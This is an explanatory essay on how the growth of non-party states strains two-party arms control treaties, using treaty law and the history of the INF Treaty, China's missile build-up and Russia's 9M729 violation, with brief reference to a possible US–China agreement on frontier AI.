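# Two-party treaties and the growing power of states outside them: the INF Treaty, three-way nuclear talks and a possible US–China bargain on AI

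## How can a state outside a treaty undermine it?

In an arms control treaty, states promise one another to limit or give up certain weapons. The states bound by the treaty are its parties. Many of the best-known nuclear treaties had only two, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia). Every other state is a non-party and may go on building what the parties have limited. This matters little while the non-parties are weak, but if one of them grows strong, the parties are still bound by limits that it doesn't face.

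The usual example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of ground-launched missiles. When the United States withdrew in 2019, China, which was not a party, had a large force of these missiles. How much China contributed to the treaty's end is disputed. The United States has since tried to bring China into nuclear talks with Russia. A US–China agreement to limit frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date) could face a similar problem if other states or firms caught up.

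### What the law allows

Under Article 34 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. Article 35 requires consent to an obligation to be express and in writing. Under Article 38, a treaty rule can also bind outside states if it becomes custom, meaning a rule that states follow because they regard it as law. A numerical cap that two rivals negotiated for themselves is unlikely to become custom.

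A state outside a treaty is not bound by it, so it breaks no promise by building up its forces. Its build-up also does not allow a party to end the treaty for "material breach" under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, since only another party can commit one. The parties can end the treaty at any time by agreement. A party that wants to withdraw on its own must rely on the treaty's exit terms or on a general ground in the Convention. If the treaty has no exit terms, Article 56 presumes that no party may withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right.

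One general ground, a "fundamental change of circumstances" under Article 62, seems to fit the rise of an outside state well. A party may invoke it only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform.

The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997) shows how hard these conditions are to meet. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a system of locks and dams on the Danube. Hungary abandoned its share of the work in 1989 and declared the treaty terminated in 1992, citing deep political change, the project's falling profitability, and new environmental knowledge and law. The judges found that the political conditions of 1977 were too loosely tied to the treaty's purpose to count as an essential basis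 of consent. They also found that any fall in profitability was too small to transform the obligations, and that the environmental developments were not completely unforeseen. They held by eleven votes to four that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty, and they reserved the plea of changed circumstances for "exceptional cases".

A party that complained of a non-party's arsenal would face the same difficulty. Negotiators can usually foresee a third power's rise. The obligation also stays the same, because keeping to 100 missiles takes the same acts whether the outsider has 10 or 200, though the sacrifice in security may be much greater. The Court left a little room for an argument based on that sacrifice, since it considered how far Hungary's expected profit had fallen rather than dismissing the point as irrelevant. Under Article 45, a state can also lose the plea if it knows the facts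 and carries on as though the treaty were in force, as parties tend to do while an outsider's arsenal grows slowly.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the Article 62 plea more promising for AI. Finke thinks it would most likely apply if a non-signatory had a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories. Such a change might well affect the basis of the signatories' consent, but it would be difficult to call unforeseen, since Finke already recommends a withdrawal clause largely because of that possibility.

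### How a withdrawal clause works

Arms control negotiators usually include a withdrawal clause so that parties don't have to rely on Article 62. The model is Article IV of the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests In The Atmosphere* (1963), a treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Article IV lets a party leave on three months' notice if it judges that its highest national interests are in danger because of "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty."

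That phrase came out of an argument about states outside the treaty. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, trace it to a British and American draft that listed nuclear explosions by "a State not a Party" among the grounds for leaving. The Americans had China in mind. According to the State Department's *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*, the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, said that Washington would feel differently about the clause if Moscow could promise that China would join within a reasonable time or would not become a danger. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, could promise neither, and warned that Moscow, for its part, would have to examine the situation if France went on testing.

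Gromyko at first wanted no withdrawal clause, and then wanted only a vague one. The State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*, records his view that the text should not single out any state. He said broad language would cover explosions anyway, and everyone would understand what it referred to. Officials in Washington thought such a clause worthless and objected, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, that it would let either side cancel the treaty on 90 days' notice for any reason. They distinguished the power to abandon a treaty, which every state has, from a legal right to leave it under its terms. The two sides compromised on the words "related to the subject matter."

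Five years later the negotiators of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) adopted the formula but made it a little stricter by requiring a state that leaves to also notify the UN Security Council and describe the events it is relying on. Nigeria wanted to state explicitly that a party could withdraw if other states' failure to join upset the balance of power in its region. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, report that Canada objected, mainly because states might then delay ratifying. The general wording stayed. The INF Treaty, the START treaty on long-range nuclear forces and the Chemical Weapons Convention have similar clauses, according to *Article IX*, the Federation of American Scientists' commentary on the exit terms of the later comprehensive test ban.

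A state that wants to leave a treaty largely decides for itself whether it has grounds to do so. Most treaties do not require a departing state to give reasons (Helfer 2012, *Terminating Treaties*). Some arms control treaties do, but the state generally still decides whether the events it cites are grave enough. The law professor Egon Schwelb, quoted in the note *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, accepted this but added that the state must decide in good faith. Both parties remain bound during the notice period. After that, as Helfer points out, one party's withdrawal from a two-party treaty ends it for both. The growing power of a state outside such a treaty can therefore lead to its lawful end if one party decides that this growth justifies leaving.

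### An example with 100 weapons

To see when a party would no longer tolerate a non-party's growth, suppose a treaty caps two parties at 100 weapons each, and both hold the full 100. A non-party starts with 10 and adds 15% a year, so after n years it has 10 × 1.15ⁿ. Its arsenal passes 50 in year 12 and 100 in year 17.

| Year | Non-party's weapons | Both rivals combined | Shortfall of a party that wants to match both | Spare weapons of a party that needs 60 |
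|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 110 | 10 | 40 |
| 5 | 20 | 120 | 20 | 40 |
| 12 | 54 | 154 | 54 | 40 |
| 17 | 108 | 208 | 108 | 40 |

Under the same treaty and facing the same outsider, a party may run short of weapons immediately, later or never, depending on what it wants them to do. A party that wants to match its two rivals combined is short from the first day, always by exactly the size of the outsider's arsenal. A party that wants twice as many weapons as the outsider has enough until year 12, and one that only wants to match the outsider has enough until year 17. A party that needs 60 weapons to retaliate after an attack always has enough under the cap.

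The figure of 60 depends on how much of its force the party expects to lose. Suppose it needs 30 weapons left after a first strike and expects to lose half its force, so it must own 60. If the outsider's new weapons could help destroy 70% of that force, the party would have to own 100, which is the cap. Hiding its weapons better or moving them around might lower the number again without changing the treaty.

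Raising the cap does not help if each party wants to match the other party and the outsider combined. Suppose the parties' forces are A and B and the outsider's are C. One party wants A to be at least B + C, and the other wants B to be at least A + C. Adding the two conditions shows that both can hold only if C is zero, so no cap satisfies both parties if the outsider has any weapons.

### Three kinds of strain

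A party may want to regain a weapon it gave up because a state outside the treaty has it. Harriman raised this possibility in 1963 when he told Gromyko that a Chinese danger might oblige the United States, to its regret, to resume testing and improve its own weapons. When a treaty bans something outright, the parties have no numerical limit to adjust. They can write an exception or accept that the outside state has a weapon they lack, or one of them can leave.

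A treaty's cap can also become too low when a third state builds up its weapons, because the two parties chose the cap with only each other in mind. The parties still accept the principle of a limit and may be able to agree on a higher one. Some treaties have had an escalator clause, which lets parties raise their limits without leaving. But any weapon that one party adds to counter the outsider could also be used against the other party.

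An outsider may also threaten one party much more than the other. In year 17 of the example, if the non-party's weapons can reach only one of the two, that party faces 208 weapons and its treaty partner faces 100. The partner has little reason to renegotiate and may even be pleased to see its rival's forces stretched. But a party on good terms with the outsider may have some influence over it. In 1963 Gromyko expected Washington and London to persuade France. Lord Hailsham, the British negotiator, promised to try but doubted how much influence Britain had.

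One outside state can cause all of these strains at once, and a treaty may still survive. France and China ignored the 1963 test ban and tested in the atmosphere for years, the National Security Archive notes, yet the treaty ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers. China's first test, in 1964, was the kind of event for which the Americans had wanted a way to withdraw, but they stayed in the treaty.

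### Cause or pretext?

A state may also leave a treaty for reasons that have little to do with the outsider it names. Helfer finds that states leave treaties from mixed motives, including to gain bargaining power. For example, in the 1970s and 1980s the United States quit the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, used its absence to press for changes, and later rejoined both. A government may also dislike limits, or have fallen out with its treaty partner over cheating. The standard withdrawal clause makes such motives harder to see, because it requires a state to cite an extraordinary event, and a state leaving for other reasons can cite a non-party's growing power.

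Four tests help to show whether an outside state caused a withdrawal or was only a pretext for it. The simplest is to look at the reasons the leaving party gave, both in its formal notice and in speeches at home. If it hardly mentioned the outside state, the case that the state caused the withdrawal is weak. Mentioning it proves less, because governments choose reasons that fit the treaty's withdrawal clause. When North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it was leaving the NPT, for example, it cited an American–South Korean military exercise and the alleged bias of international nuclear inspectors. Bunn and Timerbaev argue that neither had much to do with the spread of nuclear weapons, the subject of the treaty. The exercise did not involve nuclear weapons, and the United States had removed its own from South Korea in 1991.

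Timing is better evidence. Similar exercises had taken place many times without prompting North Korea to leave. It gave notice immediately after the inspectors' governing board backed their request to see more sites. For a growing outside state, the equivalent evidence would be a jump in its forces, or a new weapon, shortly before the exit. Steady growth of 15% a year is weak evidence because it is compatible with an exit in almost any year.

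It also matters whether permitted weapons could have met the need. The 1963 treaty allowed underground testing, so the United States could keep improving its weapons after China's first nuclear test without leaving the treaty, which may be part of why it stayed. If a permitted alternative would have worked about as quickly and cheaply, the outside state is a poor explanation for an exit. It is a better explanation if the alternative was much slower or more expensive, and the argument then depends on military details.

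The last test is whether the treaty would have survived without the non-party. This test matters most but is the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe what would have happened. If the other party was also cheating, and the cheating alone would have ended the treaty, removing the outsider would not have saved it. But the outsider might also have been enough to end the treaty alone, in which case stopping the cheating would not have saved it either. The best available evidence is often what the leaving party was prepared to accept before it left. A government that sincerely offers to stay if its partner returns to compliance is willing to tolerate the outsider's weapons.

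## What did the INF Treaty ban, and what did China build outside it?

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on December 8, 1987. The treaty banned a class of missiles outright, so the parties had no numerical limit they could raise if an outside state built the same kind.

### The terms

The INF Treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. It covered ballistic missiles, which coast along an arc after a short powered climb, and cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft. Its definitions include any ground-launched missile for delivering a weapon and do not mention nuclear warheads, so the ban also applied to conventional missiles.

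The treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance to which a party had tested it, and a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. The parties had 18 months to destroy their missiles with ranges up to 1,000 km and three years to destroy the rest. They could not make or flight-test new ones.

By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group. For the American Pershing II, for example, crews burned or blew up the rocket stages and cut the launch vehicles in two while inspectors watched. Each country could remove the nuclear warhead and guidance system first, so the treaty eliminated missiles but not warheads.

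Each party could inspect the other's missile bases and support sites for 13 years, with up to 20 visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Visits to watch missiles being destroyed did not count toward this total of 185. Inspectors could also continuously monitor the gates of one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The State Department (2001) announced that inspections would end on May 31, 2001. The ban had no end date, so the parties then had to check on each other with satellites and other intelligence. The United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile years after the right to inspect had expired.

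The treaty had the usual withdrawal clause, which required six months' notice. After the Soviet Union broke up, the treaty extended to twelve successor states, but no country from outside the United States and the former Soviet Union ever joined.

### Why ships and aircraft stayed free

The ban did not apply to missiles launched from ships, submarines or aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, so a destroyer could legally carry a cruise missile that was banned on a truck. A party could even test a sea- or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land if the launcher was used only for tests and looked different from an operational one.

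The exemption came about partly because the talks had started with a dispute over land-based missiles in Europe. The State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* traces the treaty's history to the mid-1970s, when the Soviet Union drew roughly level with the United States in long-range weapons and soon afterwards began replacing its older intermediate-range missiles with the SS-20, a mobile missile that carried three warheads. In December 1979 the NATO allies decided to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate.

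Soviet negotiators also wanted to count nuclear-capable aircraft. The Americans refused because many of those aircraft also had conventional roles in NATO's defense. The US Navy was meanwhile putting Tomahawk cruise missiles on its ships, some with nuclear warheads and some with conventional ones. Inspectors could not easily have told the two apart without boarding the ships, which the Navy did not want. The separate START talks dealt with long-range bombers and submarine missiles.

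Both parties could therefore still hit targets at INF range from the sea and the air. Americans later argued over whether these alternatives were enough to face China or whether they also needed land-based missiles. Ships and aircraft can move across an ocean, but they cost far more than a truck-mounted launcher, and a ship that has fired its missiles usually has to return to port to reload.

### Third countries in the negotiations

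States outside the treaty complicated the negotiations from the start. When formal talks opened in Geneva in November 1981, the United States offered to cancel its planned missile deployment in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its intermediate-range missiles. Moscow wanted to count British and French nuclear missiles on the Western side. In December 1982 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to cut Soviet missiles in Europe to 162, the number Britain and France had, if the Americans deployed none.

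Moscow asked for a force equal to those of its rivals combined, as in the 100-weapon example, while Washington wanted equal limits for the two parties. Britain and France refused to let anyone else bargain over their forces, and Washington backed them. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in November 1983 as the first American missiles arrived.

Gorbachev dropped the demand in 1986, although Britain and France had given up nothing. He could do so because the Soviet Union did not need SS-20s to deter them. It had thousands of long-range warheads that could reach both countries.

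More than a third of the SS-20s were in Soviet Asia, within reach of China and Japan. A limit that applied only in Europe would have left these missiles in place, and Soviet crews could have moved them west in a crisis. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev provisionally agreed to have no intermediate-range missiles in Europe and 100 warheads each elsewhere, with the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones in the United States. Japan and China pressed for the Asian missiles to go too, and a total ban was easier to verify than a small remaining force. Gorbachev agreed to give up the last 100 warheads in July 1987.

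China gained from a treaty it had not joined. The treaty eliminated the Soviet INF-range missiles that could reach China, while China kept its own. A treaty limited to Europe would have let the United States put INF-range missiles in Asia as China's force grew, but the worldwide ban prevented this.

West Germany, also outside the treaty, owned 72 Pershing IA missiles whose nuclear warheads the United States held. Moscow objected to leaving them in place, and in August 1987 Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap them once the superpowers had destroyed theirs. His promise removed the missiles without making West Germany a party. It worked because West Germany was a close American ally whose missiles were useless as nuclear weapons without American warheads, which gave the United States leverage it did not have over China.

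### What China built

In 1987 China had a small force of nuclear-armed INF-range missiles, mainly the liquid-fueled DF-3 (short for Dong Feng, or "East Wind"). China began building a conventional missile force in the early 1990s, after seeing American precision weapons in the Gulf War, according to The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report*.

The Taiwan crisis of 1995–96 gave China another reason to build missiles. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, and Chinese leaders worried about how close to their shores US forces could operate. *How Are China's Land-based Conventional Missile Forces Evolving?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, links that experience to China's later anti-ship missiles. In 2000 the Pentagon still considered China's missiles mostly short-ranged and not very accurate.

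The ranges and targets below come from the US Department of Defense's latest report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*.

| Missiles | Class | Range (km) | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-11A, DF-15, DF-16 | Short-range ballistic | 300–1,000 | Land |
| DF-17, DF-21 | Medium-range ballistic | 1,500–2,000 | Land and ships |
| CJ-10, CJ-100 | Cruise | 1,500–2,000 | Land and ships |
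| DF-26 | Intermediate-range ballistic | 3,000–4,000 | Land and ships |
| DF-27 | Intercontinental ballistic | 5,000–8,000 | Land and ships |

The short-range missiles are mainly for use against Taiwan. According to CSIS, around 2020 many of the brigades with DF-11As and DF-15s were in the coastal provinces opposite the island, and their missiles could hit it within six to eight minutes of launch. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taipei, China fired ballistic missiles into the waters around Taiwan, and at least four flew over the island.

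China has since been replacing the older types. *Chinese land-based missile brigades, 2026* (Kristensen et al., 2026) lists only one brigade each with the DF-11A and the DF-15B, but at least four with the DF-17. The DF-17 releases a glider that can maneuver at more than five times the speed of sound, which makes it hard to intercept.

The DF-21 began as a nuclear missile, and China later added conventional versions. One of them, the DF-21D, has a range of about 1,550 km and is probably the world's first operational ballistic missile for attacking ships. The DF-26 can reach all of India, large parts of Russia, and Guam, where the United States has a major air base.

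The DF-26 can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has assigned about 100 nuclear warheads to the whole DF-26 force and that most of the missiles have conventional missions. It warns that the United States could mistake a conventional DF-26 launch against one of its bases for a nuclear attack.

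### How many missiles?

The most recent overall count is in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Posture Hearing*, the statement Lieutenant General James Adams gave Congress in 2026 as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The table lists his figures for missiles alongside two estimates of launchers in 2020, one by the Pentagon and one by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London. CSIS reports both estimates.

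| Class | Launchers, 2020 (Pentagon) | Launchers, 2020 (IISS) | Missiles, 2025 (Adams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range ballistic | 250 | 189 | 900 |
| Medium-range ballistic | 150 | 94 | 1,300 |
| Intermediate-range ballistic | 200 | 72 | 550 |
| Ground-launched cruise | 100 | 70 | 300 |

The medium-range figures differ partly because CSIS left nuclear-only DF-21s out of the IISS figure. That omission does not explain the gap in the intermediate-range row, which consists entirely of DF-26s and where the Pentagon's number is almost three times as high. Kristensen and colleagues caution that American estimates rarely come with evidence and can reflect worst-case thinking, but their current DF-26 estimate matches the Pentagon's figure of about 300 launchers, up from 18 in 2018. They place these launchers in eight brigades and think two more brigades may be on the way.

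Missiles outnumber launchers because crews can reload. *New Pentagon maps show the reach of China's expanding missile force* (2026), a post on *Missile Defense News*, a blog that excerpts press coverage, quotes a Pentagon figure of 300 launchers for China's 1,300 medium-range missiles. China could fire at most 300 of them in a first salvo, and a larger stockpile would let it keep firing for longer.

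China's missile force is no longer growing in every class. By Adams's count, China added 50 intermediate-range missiles between 2024 and 2025, while its stock of ground-launched cruise missiles fell from 400 to 300 and the numbers in the other two classes did not change.

### The 95% estimate

In April 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, then commander of US forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95% of China's land-based missile force would violate the INF Treaty if China were a party. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *PACOM Boss Says INF Treaty is Outdated* reports that he also gave senators a figure of 90%. When Senator Tom Cotton asked how many such missiles he had, Harris replied, "I have none, sir," according to Fox News' *Adm. Harris*.

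A rough update using Adams's figures gives China about 3,450 land-based missiles in 2025, including 400 intercontinental missiles. If all 900 short-range missiles could fly at least 500 km, the treaty would have banned 3,050 missiles, or 88%. If none of them could, it would have banned 2,150, or 62%. The true share is probably in between, since CSIS gives the DF-11 a range of only 280 to 300 km but the DF-15 600 km.

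Both percentages count the DF-17 as a banned missile, which is debatable. The treaty defined a ballistic missile as one that follows a ballistic path for most of its flight, and a cruise missile as a self-propelled vehicle. An unpowered glider like the DF-17's arguably fits neither definition. But Harris believed the treaty would hinder similar American weapons.

To join the INF Treaty, China would have had to scrap most of its land-based missiles, including nearly all the conventional ones it had built for a war over Taiwan. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles between them under the treaty, but they kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons.

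The percentage is a poor measure of the threat. It would be the same if China had only 20 missiles and 19 were in the banned range, and it was probably high in 1987 too, when China's force was small. It can also fall while the danger grows, because every new intercontinental missile lowers it. And it covers only land-based missiles. Harris had none, but his ships and aircraft carried cruise missiles that the treaty allowed.

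### Other states with INF-range missiles

India's Agni-2 and Agni-3 missiles have maximum ranges of 3,500 and 5,000 km, according to CSIS, and probably carry mainly nuclear warheads. Pakistan built its Shaheen and Ghauri missiles with India in mind. North Korea has tested missiles that can reach Japan and Guam. Israel has never officially acknowledged its Jericho missiles.

Iran's missiles can reach Israel and American bases around the Persian Gulf. Harris raised Iran as well as China in 2017, after an Iranian missile test that January. The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that, in Adams's assessment, Iran still had thousands of missiles and attack drones after coalition strikes on its forces.

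## Did China's missiles bring the INF Treaty down?

The INF Treaty collapsed after Russia built and deployed a banned missile and the United States then withdrew. Officials in both countries had complained for years that the treaty barred them from building missiles that China and other states could build, so China may have influenced either decision. But the two governments had different motives, and China may have mattered much more to one than to the other.

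### Russia's complaints about its neighbors

In January 2005 the Russian defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, asked his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld, how Washington would react if Russia left the treaty. Russian sources told the Financial Times that Rumsfeld "did not care," according to *So Long, INF?* (2005), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, but SpaceWar's *Russia Rattles Missile Treaty* reports that the suggestion startled him. Ivanov called the treaty a relic of the Cold War in 2006, as Brookings recounts. In February 2007 he told the Russian parliament that it had been "a big mistake," according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Serious About INF Treaty Abrogation*.

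Russian officials did not always name the same countries. Three days after Ivanov's speech, President Vladimir Putin complained in Munich that North and South Korea, India, Iran, Pakistan and Israel had such missiles. His list, which appears in the Jamestown Foundation's *Two-Plus-Two Talks in Moscow Leave a Big Minus*, left out China. Ivanov included China in a list that the Carnegie Endowment (2007) reported that spring. Robert Gates, Rumsfeld's successor, recalls in his memoir, which the Congressional Research Service cites, that Ivanov told him in private that he wanted to leave the treaty so that Russia could deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China.

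Putin may have left out China to avoid offending a partner. When Ivanov complained again in 2014 about countries with missiles on an arc from North Korea to Israel, Petr Topychkanov of the Carnegie Moscow Center said that China and India would want to know whether Russia feared their missiles enough to give up the treaty.

The complaint was accurate. Anatoly Antonov, then deputy defense minister, said in 2014 that only France and China had such missiles in 1987, apart from the two superpowers. By his count, almost 30 countries now had them, most of them close to Russia. Few of these missiles could reach the American mainland, although many could reach American bases and allies. Their spread therefore put more strain on Russia than on the United States.

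### The offer of a worldwide ban

On October 12, 2007, Putin told Gates and the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, that it would be difficult for Russia to stay in the treaty unless it became "universal in nature" (The Washington Times, 2007). Simon Saradzhyan, a security analyst in Moscow, told reporters that the threat to leave was a short-term bargaining chip in wider arms control talks. But in the medium term, he said, Russia did want better means of deterring neighbors that were free to acquire these missiles (Oneindia, 2007).

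Washington agreed to a joint appeal, and on October 25 the two governments presented a *Joint United States-Russian Statement* (2007) on the treaty at the UN General Assembly. They reaffirmed their support for the treaty, noted that it limited only a few states, and called on all interested countries to discuss giving up the same missiles. The Russian ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, called the situation "paradoxical," according to the UN record of the *First Committee 17th meeting* (2007).

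In February 2008 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, took a draft ban on intermediate and shorter range missiles to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body of 65 states in Geneva. The Acronym Institute's *Draft Text on eliminating intermediate and shorter range missiles* (2008) reproduces its ten articles. One contains the ban and another gives it unlimited duration. The other eight leave almost everything to later agreement, including inspections, definitions and the procedure for destroying missiles.

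The plan soon stalled. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Pushes Pacts as U.S. Kills Satellite* reports that by mid-February no government had publicly answered the October appeal. A US State Department official called the draft "well-intentioned" but thought a single treaty could not suit regions as different as South Asia and the Middle East. The Conference worked by consensus and had not negotiated a treaty since 1996. China, Iran and Pakistan, three of the countries whose missiles worried Moscow, were members and were already holding up its agenda. In March 2009, Lavrov was still asking for a detailed discussion, according to UN Geneva (2009).

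A better draft would probably have failed too, because Russia and the United States had no INF-range missiles left to trade. In 1987 each had given up missiles that the other feared. Twenty years later they were asking China to scrap most of its land-based missile force, and they did not offer cuts in ships, aircraft or long-range weapons in return.

Russia's own good faith is also doubtful. By the time of the appeal it was probably already developing a missile that the treaty banned.

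### The 9M729 missile

The banned missile was a ground-launched cruise missile that Russia calls the 9M729 and NATO calls the SSC-8. In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, gave the fullest public account of its development. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, he said Russia had probably begun the work by the mid-2000s and had finished a full flight-test program by 2015.

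Coats said Russia had disguised the program by splitting the tests into two types. It fired the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher, but to less than 500 km. Each test looked permissible by itself, but together they gave Russia a missile of banned range that it could fire from a truck. The treaty's limits applied to a cruise missile's maximum range, so the short flights did not make the missile legal.

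American intelligence noticed the testing in 2008 but at first could not tell that the missile was meant to be launched from land. The Obama administration raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. Russia apparently deployed the missile in December 2016. General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed the deployment to Congress the following March.

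Russia denied doing anything wrong. It did not acknowledge that the 9M729 existed until Washington published the name in late 2017, and then maintained that the missile had flown less than 480 km in a test at maximum range. It also made its own accusations, including that American missile-defense launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

At a last meeting in Geneva in January 2019, Russia reportedly offered to display the missile if the Americans would show that their launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused because they could not have determined the missile's range by looking at it. They insisted that Russia destroy the missiles and their launchers.

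The United States published its conclusions but not the flight data behind them, so outsiders cannot check the missile's range. The accusation is still very likely correct. Two administrations with opposite views of arms control made it, NATO endorsed it, and Russia changed its story when the United States named the missile.

### Did Russia break the treaty because of its neighbors or because of NATO?

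Russia denied breaking the treaty, so it never gave a reason for breaking it. Its officials did explain why they disliked the treaty, and neighbors were only one of their reasons. In February 2007 General Yuri Baluyevsky, chief of the general staff, threatened to withdraw over American plans for a missile shield in Eastern Europe, as DefenceTalk's *Russia May Scrap US Arms Control Treaty* (2007) reported. In 2014, after leaving that post, he said that INF-range missiles could target cities in Poland, Romania and the Baltic states and "cool the heads" of their leaders.

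Resentment of the treaty within the Russian military predated both complaints. Russian generals argued that the treaty should never have covered the SS-23, a Soviet missile that they said had never flown more than 400 km in tests. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts think the military wanted the banned class of missiles back regardless of the threats Russia faced.

The timing doesn't settle why Russia started the program, because the reported start date is vague. A start by the mid-2000s fits Ivanov's question to Rumsfeld in 2005, but the number of missiles around Russia was rising gradually, and no single jump explains the decision. The shield plans that Baluyevsky attacked in 2007 came too late to have prompted the program. NATO's expansion to the Baltic states in 2004 and its growing stock of precision weapons came early enough to have done so. Russia's deployment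 in December 2016 came seven months after the American missile-defense site in Romania became operational.

Russia's other weapons are better evidence. Against China, it had long-range nuclear forces and another land-based missile, the ballistic RS-26. Russia had tested the RS-26 once to about 5,800 km, just over the treaty's upper limit, and twice to about 2,050 km. The United States did not list it as a violation, and reports suggested that Russia would station it at Irkutsk in Siberia, within range of China but not of Europe. Russia also had legal cruise missiles for use against southern neighbors. In 2015, its ships in the Caspian Sea fired some of these at targets in Syria more than 1,500 km away.

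The substitutes that the treaty permitted were weaker in Europe. CSIS's *Leaving the INF Treaty Now Is the Right Call* argues that Russia is "seriously outmatched" by NATO at sea and in the air, so it needed land-based missiles that would survive an attack, and that these were also cheaper. Selva told Congress that Russia had deliberately deployed the 9M729 to threaten NATO facilities. His opinion is some evidence of Russia's motive, though he was describing a rival's intentions. The missile was also mobile, so Russia could have moved it east.

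Russia's secrecy is hard to explain if it was worried mainly about its neighbors. It could have cited their missiles under the withdrawal clause, waited six months and then openly built the missiles the treaty banned. But withdrawing would also have freed the United States to bring missiles back to Europe, while cheating kept the Americans bound for another decade. That advantage mattered much more against NATO than against China or Iran.

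Russia therefore probably broke the treaty mainly because of NATO and because its generals had never accepted the loss of these missiles. Its neighbors were a real but secondary concern, and a convenient one to mention in public. Confidence in this conclusion is only moderate because no Russian record of the decision is public. It is more certain that China's missiles alone did not cause the violation, since Russia would still have faced NATO if China had joined the ban.

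### The American debate before 2018

American officials were slower to complain about outsiders. In *A Cold War Missile Treaty That's Doing Us Harm*, published in the Wall Street Journal in August 2011, John Bolton and Paula DeSutter argued that the threats now came from China, Iran and North Korea, all outside the treaty, and that the United States should change the treaty or throw it out. Both had handled arms control in the George W. Bush administration. They did not base their argument on Russian cheating. They wrote that the old problems with Soviet compliance had ended satisfactorily, and Washington did not publicly accuse Russia of a new violation until three years later.

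Arms Control Wonk's *Bolton and DeSutter on INF* (2011) objected that Bolton and DeSutter's article mentioned an Iranian threat in its subtitle but never explained how new American intermediate-range missiles would counter it.

At a House hearing in July 2014, shortly before the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, Jim Thomas (2014) testified that China was "actively exploiting an intermediate-range missile gap." Another witness, Stephen Rademaker (2014), doubted that the treaty could survive in the long term, because it was getting harder to explain why only the United States and a few former Soviet states should go without missiles that everyone else could have. Yet the Exchange Monitor reported that all three experts at the hearing advised against leaving the treaty in response to Russia's violations. Rademaker thought that Moscow would welcome an American exit.

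After reports of the Russian deployment in 2017, Congress told the Pentagon to start a program for a conventional, road-mobile cruise missile of INF range. That December, after a year-long review, the Trump administration announced that it would keep negotiating, impose sanctions on the companies behind the 9M729 and begin research on an American missile. The treaty allowed research but not testing or production. The administration promised to end the sanctions and the research if Russia came back into compliance. Russian compliance would not have removed China's missiles, so at that point the administration was, at least officially, willing to stay in the treaty despite them.

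### What reasons did the United States give for leaving?

President Donald Trump reversed that policy on October 20, 2018, when he announced that the United States would leave the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service, he gave two reasons: Russia was violating the treaty, and China was not in it. He said both were adding intermediate-range missiles, so the United States would have to develop them too. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, observed that the emphasis on China was new and that Moscow had previously complained about China more than Washington had. The argument was new for a president, but Bolton, who had become Trump's national security adviser in April, had been making it for seven years.

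The United States then gave formal notice of withdrawal on February 2, 2019. *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019), published by the American Society of International Law, quotes the State Department's announcement that it was withdrawing under Article XV because of extraordinary events "arising from Russia's continued noncompliance." The department said the treaty would terminate unless Russia eliminated all its 9M729 missiles, launchers and associated equipment within six months. The stated legal ground was Russia's breach alone, with no mention of China.

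Trump's statement the day before also named only Russia. A White House fact sheet issued that day blamed the Russian violation at length, but also said that China and Iran "each possess more than 1,000 INF Treaty-range missiles." When the withdrawal took effect on August 2, *Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty* (2019) called it a direct result of Russia's violations.

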